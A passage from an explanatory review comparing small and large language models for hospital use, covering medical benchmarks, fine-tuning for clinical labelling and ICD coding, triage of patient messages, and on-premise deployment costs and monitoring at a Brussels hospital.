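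The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* allows a better comparison. Google tested Qwen3 VL 4B, a small general model, and Gemini 3 Pro, its own large commercial model, on questions they had to answer from memory and on questions that came with the relevant text. MedXpertQA is a set of especially difficult medical questions.

| Test | Text supplied | Qwen3 VL 4B (%) | Gemini 3 Pro (%) | Gap (points) |
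|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA, text only | None | 17.5 | 78.2 | 60.7 |
| MedQA | None | 76.8 | 95.1 | 18.3 |
| EHRQA | Invented patient records | 87.3 | 95.2 | 7.9 |
| PubMedQA | Research abstract | 74.8 | 82.2 | 7.4 |
| EHRNoteQA | Discharge summaries | 90.6 | 95.0 | 4.4 |

The gap of 60.7 points on MedXpertQA does not measure stored knowledge alone, because the benchmark also requires difficult reasoning. The gaps on questions about supplied text are small in percentage points, but the relative difference in errors can still be large. Qwen3 VL 4B got 9.4 percent of the questions about discharge summaries wrong, almost twice Gemini 3 Pro's 5.0 percent.

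Training can make a small model better at reading health records without adding parameters. Google's MedGemma 4B answered 67.6 percent of the EHRQA questions correctly. For version 1.5, which is the same size, Google added training on similar questions, and the score rose to 89.6 percent, less than a point below MedGemma 27B. The same update raised the MedQA score by only 4.7 points, and the score on EHRNoteQA, which Google had not trained the model for, by just one point. A small model can evidently learn to read a particular kind of record very well, but the skill may not carry over to other kinds.

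### A medical model with 0.1 billion parameters

If small size mainly limits stored knowledge, an extremely small model should still be able to use a text it is given. Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MedLLM* with a 0.1B-parameter model. They pretrained it from scratch on general web text, continued pretraining on about 3 billion tokens of text resembling medical questions, and then fine-tuned a separate copy for each of three question sets.

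On PubMedQA, where the models are given the relevant text, MedLLM scored 58.2 percent and PMC-LLaMA, a medical 7B model, scored 72.9 percent. The team concludes that MedLLM nearly matches the medical 7B model when the text is supplied, and the paper's abstract gives the gap as 2.9 points, but the gap in these results is 14.7 points. MedLLM scored higher than Zephyr 7B (43.0 percent), but Zephyr had not been trained on this task. About 55 percent of the correct answers in the PubMedQA test are "yes". MedLLM's score is poor evidence that such a small model can read an abstract, because a program that always answered "yes" would come within a few points of it.

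The evidence on stored knowledge is stronger. MedLLM scored 28.1 percent on MedQA and 34.9 percent on MedMCQA, where guessing would give 25. During the medical training, Rahman and colleagues tracked perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity on medical text fell by half, from 27.3 to 13.6, but over most of that training, accuracy on MedMCQA rose only from 26.5 to 26.7 percent. The model got better at predicting medical text without learning facts it could use in an examination. Having too few parameters is a plausible reason, though 3 billion tokens is also very little medical text.

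### When the supplied text is wrong

Supplying text helps only if the model uses it sensibly, and a search program can retrieve wrong pages as well as right ones. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 920 pairs of web pages that gave opposite answers to yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee can help people lose weight. Experts had established the right answer to each question from scientific evidence. The models answered each question with no page, with the correct page, with the wrong page and with both.

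| Model | No page (%) | Correct page (%) | Wrong page (%) | Both, correct page first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.3 | 28.6 | 26.0 | 27.0 |
| BioMed-Llama 3.2 1B | 33.8 | 48.3 | 35.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.3 | 76.7 | 54.7 | 66.0 |
| Meditron3-Qwen2.5 7B | 83.8 | 87.6 | 41.5 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 |

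These results suggest that model size matters for reading. GPT-4o, a large commercial model, did no better than the 7B and 8B models when given no page, but much better when given the correct one. The scores without a page are weak evidence of what the models know, because there are only 81 different questions and always answering "no" would score 73.5 percent.

All three small general models unexpectedly did worse with the correct page than with none. The prompt may be partly responsible. It gave the question first, then a page that averaged 2,347 words, with no reminder of the question afterwards. The team compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" immediately after the page's last word.

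But Meditron3-8B received the same prompts and reached 91.1 percent, 21 points more than Llama 3.1 8B. An 8B model can therefore use a long page well, and medical training probably helped here. The same model answered "John Doe" at Lausanne and rarely reported missing answers in long records. This test could not reveal either weakness because it offered only two answers, one of which was always right.

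Zhang and colleagues count resistance to the wrong page as a strength, and it is one for a patient searching the web. But a nurse who asks which dose is given in a letter from the hospital's own records needs the dose in the letter, even if it is unusual. The prompt also told the models to answer from the page, so a model that resisted the wrong page was not following its instructions. A hospital would want the model to report the dose in the letter and add that it looks wrong, and a yes-or-no test can't measure whether it does both.

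### What examinations leave out

The writer of an examination case has already picked out the findings that matter, left out most of the rest and made sure that one answer is right. On a ward, someone first has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite earlier work in which models' accuracy could fall to less than a tenth of its original level when researchers turned MedQA cases into step-by-step consultations. Newer systems can do far better at such exercises. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports 83 percent accuracy on very hard simulated cases, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians with reference materials.

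Examinations also give every mistake the same weight. A model loses one point whether it confuses two muscles or chooses a drug that could kill the patient. Two models with the same score could therefore differ greatly in how dangerous their errors are, and none of these question sets would measure that difference.

The official answers are not always right. All twelve models missed 107 of the 3,076 questions, and on 94 of those at least eight models chose the same alternative answer. A newer Claude model reviewed the 107 official answers and rejected 65 as wrong, outdated, ambiguous or no better than an alternative. Clinicians have not yet checked its judgments. Removing those 65 questions hardly changed the ranking, so the comparison between smaller and larger models still holds, but differences of a point or two between models mean little.

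A doctor also cannot use a model's score to decide which individual answers to trust. Nananukul and Kejriwal print the responses of the two Qwen models to one anatomy question. Both explanations are fluent, confidently worded and about equally long, but they differ on one anatomical fact, which the smaller model got wrong. A reader who did not know that fact could not tell from the writing which explanation was correct.

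## Compact models trained for a single clinical task

Most of the tests so far used small models without further training. A hospital can also train one on its own examples, and this is the strongest case for small models. At Lausanne, the fine-tuned RoBERTa network scored 0.94 at finding personal details, far ahead of the six models that had only instructions. Newer studies suggest that a trained small model can beat a much larger one given only instructions and a few examples. But few of these studies trained the larger model too, and when researchers trained both, the larger one usually scored higher.

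### How a model learns from labelled notes

Suppose a hospital wants to mark every drug in its letters. Staff first mark the drugs in a few hundred letters by hand. The model then reads these letters and estimates, for each token, how probable each label is. Its error on a token is

error = −log(probability of the correct label).

An untrained model might give "amoxicillin" a probability of 0.20 of being a drug in the sentence "She stopped amoxicillin because of a rash". The error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is 1.61. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error, which falls to 0.11 when the probability reaches 0.90. With enough examples, the model also recognises drugs that never appeared in the training letters, because phrases such as "500 mg twice daily" tend to follow a drug's name.

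A model trained for a single task doesn't need to follow a wide range of instructions, and RoBERTa takes none. Such a model also needs little stored knowledge when the letter contains the answer, though some labels, such as the side effects of immunotherapy, still require medical judgement.

Adjusting every parameter of an 8B model takes more than 140 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to a review of earlier work by Elvas and Carvalho (2026), in *Domain-specific versus general large language models*. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs far less. It leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small correction to some of the matrices, the tables of numbers that make up the model:

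new matrix = old matrix + (α / r) × B × A.

B has only r columns and A only r rows, and α is a fixed scaling factor. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 8, A and B together contain 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many. One team in the review combined LoRA with 4-bit rounding and trained Llama 3.1 8B in 24 hours on one consumer graphics card, using about 13 gigabytes of memory. Lausanne's old 24-gigabyte cards have enough memory for that, but they might be too slow or not support the software.

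### Four ways to adapt a small model, tested in Italian

Early evidence for small trained models comes from *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023), in which Lehman, Hernandez and colleagues compared models with 220 million to 175 billion parameters on three tasks with clinical text. Small models that the team trained on the tasks beat GPT-3, the largest model, which was given only examples in its prompt. Pretraining on clinical notes also let smaller models match or beat larger ones trained on general text. General models have improved greatly since then, so both findings need to be tested again with current models.

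Ferrazzi, Franzin and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs for Medical NLP*, provide some. They adapted Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, each with and without instruction tuning, to five kinds of Italian medical task:

- marking drugs, diseases, symptoms and body parts
- filling in a case report form from a clinical note
- linking each medical test to its result
- answering examination questions
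- marking the claims and premises in a medical argument

The team compared four methods: putting four worked examples in the prompt, enforcing the output format with constrained decoding, fine-tuning with LoRA on about 5,500 examples, and continued pretraining followed by fine-tuning. The continued pretraining used about 400 million words of text, including almost two million anonymised records from an Italian emergency department. The table shows average scores out of 100 for the instruction-tuned versions, with each kind of task weighted equally.

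| Method | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 14.3 | 17.0 | 24.2 |
| Constrained output | 16.0 | 19.2 | 25.2 |
| Four examples | 18.4 | 17.0 | 33.8 |
| Four examples and constrained output | 24.2 | 17.3 | 36.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 56.8 | 59.0 | 63.9 |
| Continued pretraining, then fine-tuning | 59.4 | 53.8 | 57.9 |

Fine-tuning helped far more than any change the team made to the prompt. Across all six models, including the four examples added an average of 9.4 points, and constraining the output added 3.8. Examples probably helped more because they show which answers are right as well as how to write them. The examples also made the models take 53 percent longer. Fine-tuning took about two hours per model on one high-end graphics card.

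Continued pretraining took another 8 to 12 hours on three cards and lowered the final score of five of the six models. The exception, the tuned version of Gemma, still got worse at three of the five kinds of task. Jeong and colleagues likewise found that medical models have almost no advantage over general ones on clinical notes once both get the same fine-tuning. The 2023 conclusion about training for the task has held up much better than the one about pretraining on clinical notes.

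### What the larger models were missing

Ferrazzi and colleagues report that their compact model outperforms models up to 30 times larger. The comparison looks like this:

| Task | Qwen3 1.7B, fine-tuned | Qwen3 32B, four examples | MedGemma 27B, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking drugs, diseases and so on | 62.6 | 49.7 | 52.4 |
| Filling in forms | 72.9 | 63.3 | 62.2 |
| Linking tests to results | 37.9 | 11.5 | 8.9 |
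| Marking arguments | 82.0 | 66.3 | 62.6 |
| Examination questions | 64.0 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Average | 63.9 | 54.7 | 53.8 |

Qwen3 32B has about 19 times as many parameters as the winning model, Qwen3 1.7B, and about 30 times as many as Gemma 3 1B. Qwen3 1.7B led Qwen3 32B by 9.2 points, a statistically significant difference at the usual 95 percent level. The best version of Gemma 3 1B led it by 4.7 points, which is not significant at that level. More than half of Qwen3 1.7B's lead comes from linking tests to results, a task on which every model did badly. Without that task, its lead shrinks to about five points.

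The larger models had no training on these tasks. They received four examples, apparently without constrained output, while the small models learned from thousands. The result is useful to a hospital that can train a 1.7B model but not a 32B one, but it doesn't show that the smaller model would perform better if both had the same training.

The scoring also favoured trained models. On every task except the examination questions, an answer counted only if it exactly matched the annotators' label, and a model trained on thousands of examples learns the annotators' conventions better than one shown four. That is useful to a hospital that wants labels in its own style, but it does not mean the model has better medical understanding.

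The fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B marked drugs in cardiology reports with an F1 score of 100, and four of the other five fine-tuned models scored almost 98 or more. Perfect scores are unusual on free text, so the team should rule out an overlap between the training and test reports.

The results on the examination questions fit the idea that small models mainly lack stored knowledge. Qwen3 1.7B answered 47.2 percent of the questions correctly from memory after fine-tuning and 80.8 percent when the prompt included relevant background.

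The small models did much worse on six datasets that the team had kept out of training. The fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B averaged 39.3 on these, compared with 61.7 for Qwen3 32B. Fine-tuning still helped the small model with familiar kinds of labelling. Its score on clinical terms in a new set of notes rose from 32.8 with the best prompt to 53.8 after training. But its score fell on all three new sets of examination questions, in one case from 51.8 to 39.4.

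### German tumour codes, with small and large models trained alike

In *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding*, Lenz, Ortiz Rosario and colleagues (2025) gave models of very different sizes the same training. Their hospital, the University Medical Center Mainz, must report tumour diagnoses to the cancer registry with codes from the German version of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The team turned public coding catalogues into 518,116 training questions and answers instead of labelling patient notes. One question was "What is the ICD-10 code for lung carcinoma of the middle lobe?" The team then tested the models on 2,024 short diagnoses that hospital staff had written and coded.

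The table shows the percentage of codes that were exactly right and the percentage that had the right first three characters, which identify the broad type of tumour.

| Model | Exact, before | Exact, after | First three, before | First three, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.4 | 40.6 | 31.5 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.9 | 45.1 | 48.5 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.7 | 42.5 | 50.4 | 77.3 |
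| Mistral NeMo 12B | 9.2 | 48.4 | 63.8 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 16.8 | 48.7 | 67.6 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.6 | 42.9 | 66.6 | 79.6 |
| Mixtral 47B | 7.4 | 47.8 | 70.7 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.8 | 57.5 | 74.4 | 83.3 |

After training, Llama 3.1 8B was almost twice as accurate as the untrained Llama 3.3 70B. Size still mattered, because training also raised the 70B model to 57.5 percent, 12 points above the 8B model. Comparing only the trained 8B model with the untrained 70B model would suggest that size hardly matters, much as in the Italian study. For the first three characters of the code, training narrowed the gap between the models from 26 points to 6. Training made up for much of the difference in size, but less of it for exact codes, which probably depend more on memorized details of the catalogue.

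Qwen3 32B did no better than the 8B models on exact codes, but its training was unstable and the team had to slow it down. The scores exclude answers without a readable code, which inflates the results for some untrained models. Before training, for example, Qwen2.5 7B gave no readable code 38 percent of the time. The team also chose the best of five rounds of training by its score on the test diagnoses, so the results after training may be slightly too high.

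Even 57.5 percent is too low for coding without human review, although 100 percent was not achievable. Two reviewers examined 100 of the diagnoses and concluded that only about 70 contained enough information for an exact code. For example, "renal tumour of the right kidney" does not indicate whether the tumour is malignant. The staff who assigned the original codes could consult the rest of the record.

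Few-shot prompting and reasoning were not substitutes for training. Putting five examples in the prompt changed exact accuracy by −1.2 to +4.3 points. The Qwen3 models' reasoning mode took more than 100 times as long and did not improve exact accuracy.

Real hospital examples might have helped more than catalogues. Lenz and colleagues cite an Austrian system that codes a diagnosis by finding similar ones in a database. Its best F1 score was 0.61 when the database held only public catalogue entries and 0.87 when it drew on about 20 million diagnoses that hospitals had already coded.

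### Real notes from Lisbon and the United States

Elvas and Carvalho also compared models on 20 notes from Lisbon's Hospital de Santa Maria, in which an oncology specialist had marked 149 items, such as diagnoses, doses and vital signs. They tested MediAlbertina, a 1.5B-parameter Portuguese model that labels text but cannot write it, and four versions of Llama with 3B or 8B parameters. MediAlbertina had been pretrained on medical text and then trained further for labelling. The Llama models were given instructions and two examples.

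MediAlbertina's F1 score was 0.430, and the Llama versions scored between 0.096 and 0.123. The 95 percent confidence intervals do not overlap, so the lead is convincing even with only 20 notes. On a laptop without a separate graphics card, MediAlbertina finished in 79 seconds, while the Llama versions took between half an hour and two hours.

The benchmark provides little evidence about how specialised and general models compare, because only the specialised model had been trained to label. The review cites a fairer comparison, in which a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.897 on three biomedical labelling sets and beat BioBERT, a much smaller medical model. MediAlbertina also performed poorly in absolute terms. It found 65 percent of the items, but about two thirds of what it marked was wrong.

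Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, show how far a hospital can get with no training at all. The team, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), asked 46 models whether each of 380 notes from two American hospitals documented each of 29 conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Conditions found (recall) | Findings that were right (precision) | F1 |
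|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9 | 54.4 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.9 | 73.0 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56.8 | 80.9 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.6 | 69.7 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4o | 64.4 | 78.5 | 70.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 66.7 | 78.8 | 72.2 |

No model under 30B parameters scored above 66.8, but the best of all 46 models scored less than six points higher. The main advantage of the larger models was that they gave fewer false positives. Qwen2.5 14B also gave few false positives, but it missed 43 percent of the conditions, which would be a serious fault in a tool for finding patients at risk.

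The study is a useful baseline, but it can't show whether training a model for the task helps, because it included no trained classifier. The reference labels are also uncertain. A medical student labelled the notes from one hospital and a first-year radiology resident labelled those from the other, so nobody could measure how often two readers would agree. Even the newest models in the study are nearly two years old. A commercial model from OpenAI converted the free-text answers into "yes" or "no", a step that a hospital would have to do locally, for instance with constrained decoding.

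### Urgent messages from patients

Patients increasingly write to their doctors through hospital websites, and an urgent message can wait for hours among prescription requests. Yesil (2026) reports in *LLMs Triage Urgent Patient Portal Messages Match Cloud Performance* that local models can identify urgent messages as well as cloud models do. The article appears to be based on *Cloud vs. On-Premise Large Language Models for Urgent Patient-Portal Message Screening*, a study by Moura Junior, Gallani and colleagues.

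Five neurologists judged the urgency of 503 messages to an American epilepsy clinic. All five agreed on 384 of them, including 13 they judged urgent. The figure of 13 and the counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Size | Location | Urgent messages found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | Cloud | 13 of 13 | 31 |
| GPT-5 | undisclosed | Cloud | 13 of 13 | 48 |
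| GPT-5 Mini | undisclosed | Cloud | 13 of 13 | 22 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109B | Local | 13 of 13 | 24 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27B | Local | 13 of 13 | 54 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 20B | Local | 9 of 13 | 8 |

Of the local models, Llama 4 Scout best matched the cloud models, but it is not small. Gemma 3 27B also found every urgent message but raised more false alarms than any other model. GPT-OSS 20B missed four. Because there were only 13 urgent messages, a model that found them all could still miss a quarter of urgent messages in the long run. When Moura Junior and colleagues used the majority opinion on all 503 messages instead, GPT-5 found 98 percent of the urgent ones and GPT-OSS 20B found 57 percent.

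None of these models had any training for the task. Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, did train small models to sort messages, by showing them pairs and teaching them which one a doctor should read first. One version learns to give the more urgent message a higher score, using the formula

probability that A is more urgent than B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

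If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the probability is 0.82. To sort an inbox, the system compares every pair of messages and ranks each message by how often it wins. An inbox of 30 messages has 435 pairs, which the hospital's server could process overnight.

Training improved the sorting by 15 to 16 points over untrained 8B models. The version that learned from scores beat the untrained GPT-OSS 120B, a model 15 times its size, but fell slightly short of larger trained models, reaching 95 percent of their performance. The Mainz results followed the same pattern.

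### What training costs a hospital

Labelling the training data is usually the most work. 2 Minute Medicine's *natural language processing nlp model sped up patient message management* describes a message classifier that shortened response times, but its developers needed 40,000 messages that a clinician had sorted into five categories. Elvas and Carvalho cite a study in which labelling took about ten minutes per document. At that rate, labelling the 3,010 documents used to train Lausanne's RoBERTa would have taken about 500 hours.

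Some tasks need far fewer labels. The same review cites an experiment in which a RoBERTa model gained little after about 439 labelled sentences. Hospitals can also get labels from work doctors have already done. Gatto and colleagues had a language model infer a message's urgency from the clinician's reply, so that advice to go to the emergency department marked the message as most urgent. For private messages, they used GPT-OSS 20B on the hospital's secure server. These labels take little extra work, but a clinician should check a sample, because the small model will learn any mistakes in them.

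A trained model also needs updating. Germany revises its diagnosis codes every year, and a model trained on the 2024 catalogue won't reflect later changes. Lenz and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in 96 hours on one graphics card. Almost all the improvement on real diagnoses came in the first of five training rounds, so an annual update might take only about 20 hours, plus time to test the new version.

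Accuracy can fall sharply when a model moves to another hospital. MediAlbertina had an F1 score of 0.848 in its developers' test and 0.430 on the 20 Lisbon notes, although differences in the labels and scoring probably explain part of the drop. The fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B in the review fell from 0.897 to 0.735 on new collections of text. Training on public catalogues may reduce this problem because the catalogues don't contain any one hospital's jargon. The Mainz models improved more on a small set of head and neck cancers from elsewhere than on the local diagnoses, but they still misread unusual local abbreviations. A hospital that adopts someone else's model should label a few hundred of its own notes to test it.

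A hospital may not need a separate complete model for each task. Ferrazzi and colleagues trained one model for all five of their tasks. A hospital can also keep one general model and load a different LoRA correction for each task. With the Mainz settings, the correction for Llama 3.1 8B contains about 3.4 million numbers and takes up 7 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the model itself. The corrections therefore add little storage, but each still needs its own labelled examples and test, and someone has to repeat that test whenever the hospital replaces the underlying model.

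## Running a larger general model inside the hospital

A hospital can download a large open-weight model and run it on its own server. The usual case for small models rests on the rule that patient data must stay in the hospital, but that rule excludes only large models run by outside companies. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes how Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, ran Qwen3-235B, a general model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on its own server. More than a thousand people there used it within five months. The hardware is beyond most hospitals, though, and the study can't show whether a smaller model would have worked as well.

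### Less computation, but the same memory

The memory a model's parameters need is

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8.

| Model | 16 bits (GB) | 8 bits (GB) | 4 bits (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 54 | 27 | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 140 | 70 | 35 |
| Qwen3-235B | 470 | 235 | 118 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 794 | 397 | 199 |
| DeepSeek-R1 671B | 1,342 | 671 | 336 |

Lausanne's three graphics cards have 72 gigabytes of memory in total, so Qwen3-235B would not fit on them even at 4 bits per parameter. The patient's record also takes up memory.

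Many large models, like the larger MedGemma 2, use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3.5-397B has 512 groups of parameters called experts. For each token, it selects ten of them and adds one that it always uses. According to Microsoft's *FW Qwen3.5 397B A17B*, only 17 billion of the 397 billion parameters are active at a time. The model therefore needs about as much calculation per token as an ordinary 17B model. But the next token may need different experts, so all 397 billion parameters have to stay in memory. Rounding the parameters saves memory, and NVIDIA (2026) distributes a 4-bit version.

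### An assistant inside the record system

Doctors at Saint-Luc open the assistant within Epic, the hospital's record system, and it can read only what the user is allowed to see. Each prompt begins with the date, the user's role and the patient's age, sex, allergies, chronic conditions, medications and vaccinations. Every medical entry includes the date it was recorded, so that the model can account for old information that may no longer be accurate.

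A program then adds up to 20 of the hospital's notes and reports, stopping at 50,000 characters. It can also fetch the ten most recent letters and imaging reports from other care providers in Brussels. For questions about medical research, the model writes a search query, and the system searches a local copy of selected PubMed articles. The model then picks the three most relevant documents. Each answer links to its sources.

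The 50,000 characters are about 8,000 words, which is shorter than three of the longest letters at Lausanne combined. Even with the outside letters added, a small model with a 128,000-token window could normally take in the same prompt, so any advantage of the 235B model would have to come from using the text better.

The one-month pilot involved 28 senior physicians in nine specialties. Eighteen (64 percent) used the assistant daily, five gave up after trying it, and the group held 482 conversations. The hospital then opened it to all physicians, nurses and students. Between May 8 and October 13, 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations, and 561 of those people used it at least weekly after their first try.

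| Purpose | Pilot (%) | Hospital-wide (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding information | 29.2 | 36.8 |
| Summarising | 29.5 | 26.5 |
| Writing notes | 15.1 | 20.7 |
| Diagnosis and other decisions | 25.1 | 11.0 |
| Other | 1.0 | 5.0 |

Most users asked for help with text the hospital already had, and small models also do best on this kind of task. The percentages are approximate because Qwen3-235B sorted the conversations itself, based on the user's first message and an automatically generated title.

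Use was also light, averaging about 15 conversations per person over the five months. Griot and colleagues report a median of one conversation per active user per day, but this can only refer to days on which a person used the assistant. Users sent 20,225 messages in 14,910 conversations, so at least 64 percent of the conversations contained only one user message.

### What users reported, and what nobody checked

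These figures measure use. Griot and colleagues chose not to measure time saved or effects on patients, and nobody checked a random sample of answers for accuracy.

The only error data come from voluntary user ratings. In the pilot, users rated 47 of 815 answers, 25 positively and 22 negatively. The most common reason they gave for a negative rating was omission (six reports), followed by misunderstanding (three), factual error (two) and hallucination (one). In the hallucination, the model wrote that doctors were considering palliative care, which the physician said was true but the notes did not mention.

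One answer lacked pathology results because the hospital had not indexed them correctly, and a larger model would not have fixed that omission. The model itself made other errors, such as confusing preventive with therapeutic doses of blood thinners and misreading parts of a score for bleeding risk.

The 22 negative ratings amount to 2.7 percent of all answers, but this is not an error rate, because users left 768 answers unrated. A positive rating did not guarantee a correct answer either, since one physician approved an answer while commenting that it had not reported the details of an eye operation correctly.

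Users gave almost no feedback after the pilot. Over five months, they rated less than 1 percent of the answers, and 100 of their 190 ratings were negative. Griot and colleagues conclude that a hospital can't monitor such a system through voluntary ratings alone. They suggest regularly reviewing a sample of conversations or training a second model to flag unsafe answers. Having clinicians review a sample would be the better start, because a second model would need testing too.

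The hospital has stricter procedures for changing the model. It tests each new version on MedQA and its own tasks, then runs a trial with selected clinicians before releasing it to everyone else. The same trial with a 27B model would show what the additional 208 billion parameters contribute.

### Summaries on a single graphics card

Until someone runs that trial, the closest evidence on summarising is *Benchmarking Large Language Models for MIMIC-IV Clinical Note Summarization* (Naemi and Sahafi, 2025). Naemi and Sahafi had 16 models summarise 30,000 MIMIC notes, averaging 1,602 words. Each model wrote one summary that stayed close to the original wording and another in its own words. They timed the local models on a server with one 40-gigabyte graphics card.

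| Model | Word overlap with the reference, close summaries (ROUGE-1) | Seconds per note on the local card |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.736 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.731 | cloud only |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.687 | 716 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.665 | 37 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.622 | 389 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.575 | 691 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.574 | 8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.535 | 5 |

Gemma 3 27B had the highest word overlap of all 16 models. It would need about 37 minutes to process 100 notes a day, while Llama 3.3 70B would need 19 hours. The 70B models were probably so slow because they overflowed into the server's ordinary memory, as the largest model did at Lausanne. On cloud hardware, both took about 25 seconds or less per note.

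The two Mixtral models show that speed depends on memory as well as computation. Both use only some of their experts for each token, which reduces computation but not the memory needed to hold the model. Mixtral-8x7B has 47 billion parameters, which fit on the card at 4 bits, and it was faster than Gemma. Mixtral-8x22B has 141 billion, which need about 70 gigabytes at 4 bits, and it took 50 times as long as Mixtral-8x7B.

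The quality scores are less trustworthy than the times. Naemi and Sahafi do not explain where the reference summaries came from, and clinicians helped refine the prompts but did not systematically assess the results. The instructions for the close summaries also required the models to copy lists, such as medications, word for word, so the scores for those summaries reward copying more than judgement.

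When the models summarised in their own words, all 16 scored between 0.801 and 0.837 on a measure of similarity in meaning. Gemma scored 0.835, and DeepSeek-R1 70B had the top score. GPT-4o's printed score of 0.810 looks like a mistake, because its precision and recall give 0.837. An 8B model scored almost the same as GPT-4o, but this can't show that their summaries are equally safe. Still, until clinicians have compared the summaries, the benchmark gives a hospital no reason to buy a larger server for summarising.

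### A diagnostic agent close to a cloud model

The evidence for using a large model is stronger in diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues, whose local agent reached 83.8 percent on the abdominal pain cases, also tested it on 551 emergency patients with seven diseases, including pneumonia and pulmonary embolism. The agent was right in 90.0 percent of cases, compared with 90.7 percent for the same system using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in the cloud. The difference is about four patients and could easily be chance, though OpenAI has since released stronger models.

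The model was a large one, Qwen3.5-397B at 8 bits per parameter. The team ran its local models on two kinds of recent high-end graphics card.

*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B, which has about a hundredth as many parameters, on the same 551 patients. The study also used VivaBench, a set of cases from published reports in many specialties.

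| Model | Study | Emergency cases (%) | VivaBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | Zhang and colleagues | 90.0 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Qiu and colleagues | 84.0 | 48.2 |
| 27B model | Qiu and colleagues | not tested | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Qiu and colleagues | not tested | 73.4 |

The two studies used different grading models, and Qiu and colleagues used only 274 of the 990 VivaBench cases, so only large differences between the studies are meaningful. The 4B model was six points behind on seven common diseases and far behind on the wider range of cases, as one would expect of a model with less stored knowledge. The 27B model closed most of the gap on the wider range. It still trailed DeepSeek by 18 cases, though some of that difference may be due to chance.

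The gap was also small when the models received a complete record. Qiu and colleagues gave them the preoperative records of 514 patients with one of two types of liver cancer. The 4B model identified the right type in 80.4 percent of patients and the 27B model in 83.9 percent.

Even 90 percent is too low for a system that works without review, so Zhang and colleagues looked for a way to identify the reliable diagnoses. They ran each case five times and measured how similar the five diagnoses were in meaning:

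consistency = sum of the similarities of all pairs / number of pairs.

Suppose four of five runs give appendicitis and one gives diverticulitis, and the similarity between the two terms is 0.6. Of the ten pairs of diagnoses, six have a similarity of 1 and four have a similarity of 0.6, so the consistency, which is the average, is 0.84. With a threshold of 0.90, the case would go to a doctor.

The team tested this mainly with another open-weight model, GLM-4.5-Air. Of the 551 cases, 272 passed the threshold, and three of those diagnoses were wrong, for an accuracy of 98.9 percent, although the true error rate could be as high as 3 percent. On VivaBench, with Qwen3.5-397B, the best result was 89.9 percent accuracy on about a third of the cases. The check does not catch errors when the model gives the same wrong diagnosis five times.

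Five runs also need five times the computation. Qiu and colleagues found a check that needs less for their 4B model. They hid the model's diagnosis and had it rate whether the findings it had collected were enough to make a diagnosis. Accepting the better-rated half of the emergency cases also gave 98.9 percent accuracy, with about a fifth of the computation per correct diagnosis. On VivaBench, no check made the 4B model reliable enough by their standard, so they sent every case to a clinician.

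Neither study shows that a hospital can safely leave any of these patients to a model. Zhang and colleagues used only past records and simulated patients, and their agent was less accurate for older people. When they withheld the history from the simulated patient, it made up symptoms, and the accuracy of GLM-4.5-Air fell from 90.6 to 70.2 percent. Real patients are usually more reliable, but some are confused or can't describe what is wrong.

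### Which hospitals can afford it

Saint-Luc's server has eight Nvidia H200 graphics cards and cost $400,000, a price that Griot and colleagues say most hospitals can't afford. The hospital also uses the server for automatic coding, research and training other models, which spreads the cost. If the server lasted five years and ran only the assistant at its 2025 rate of use, the hardware alone would cost about $2.30 per conversation.

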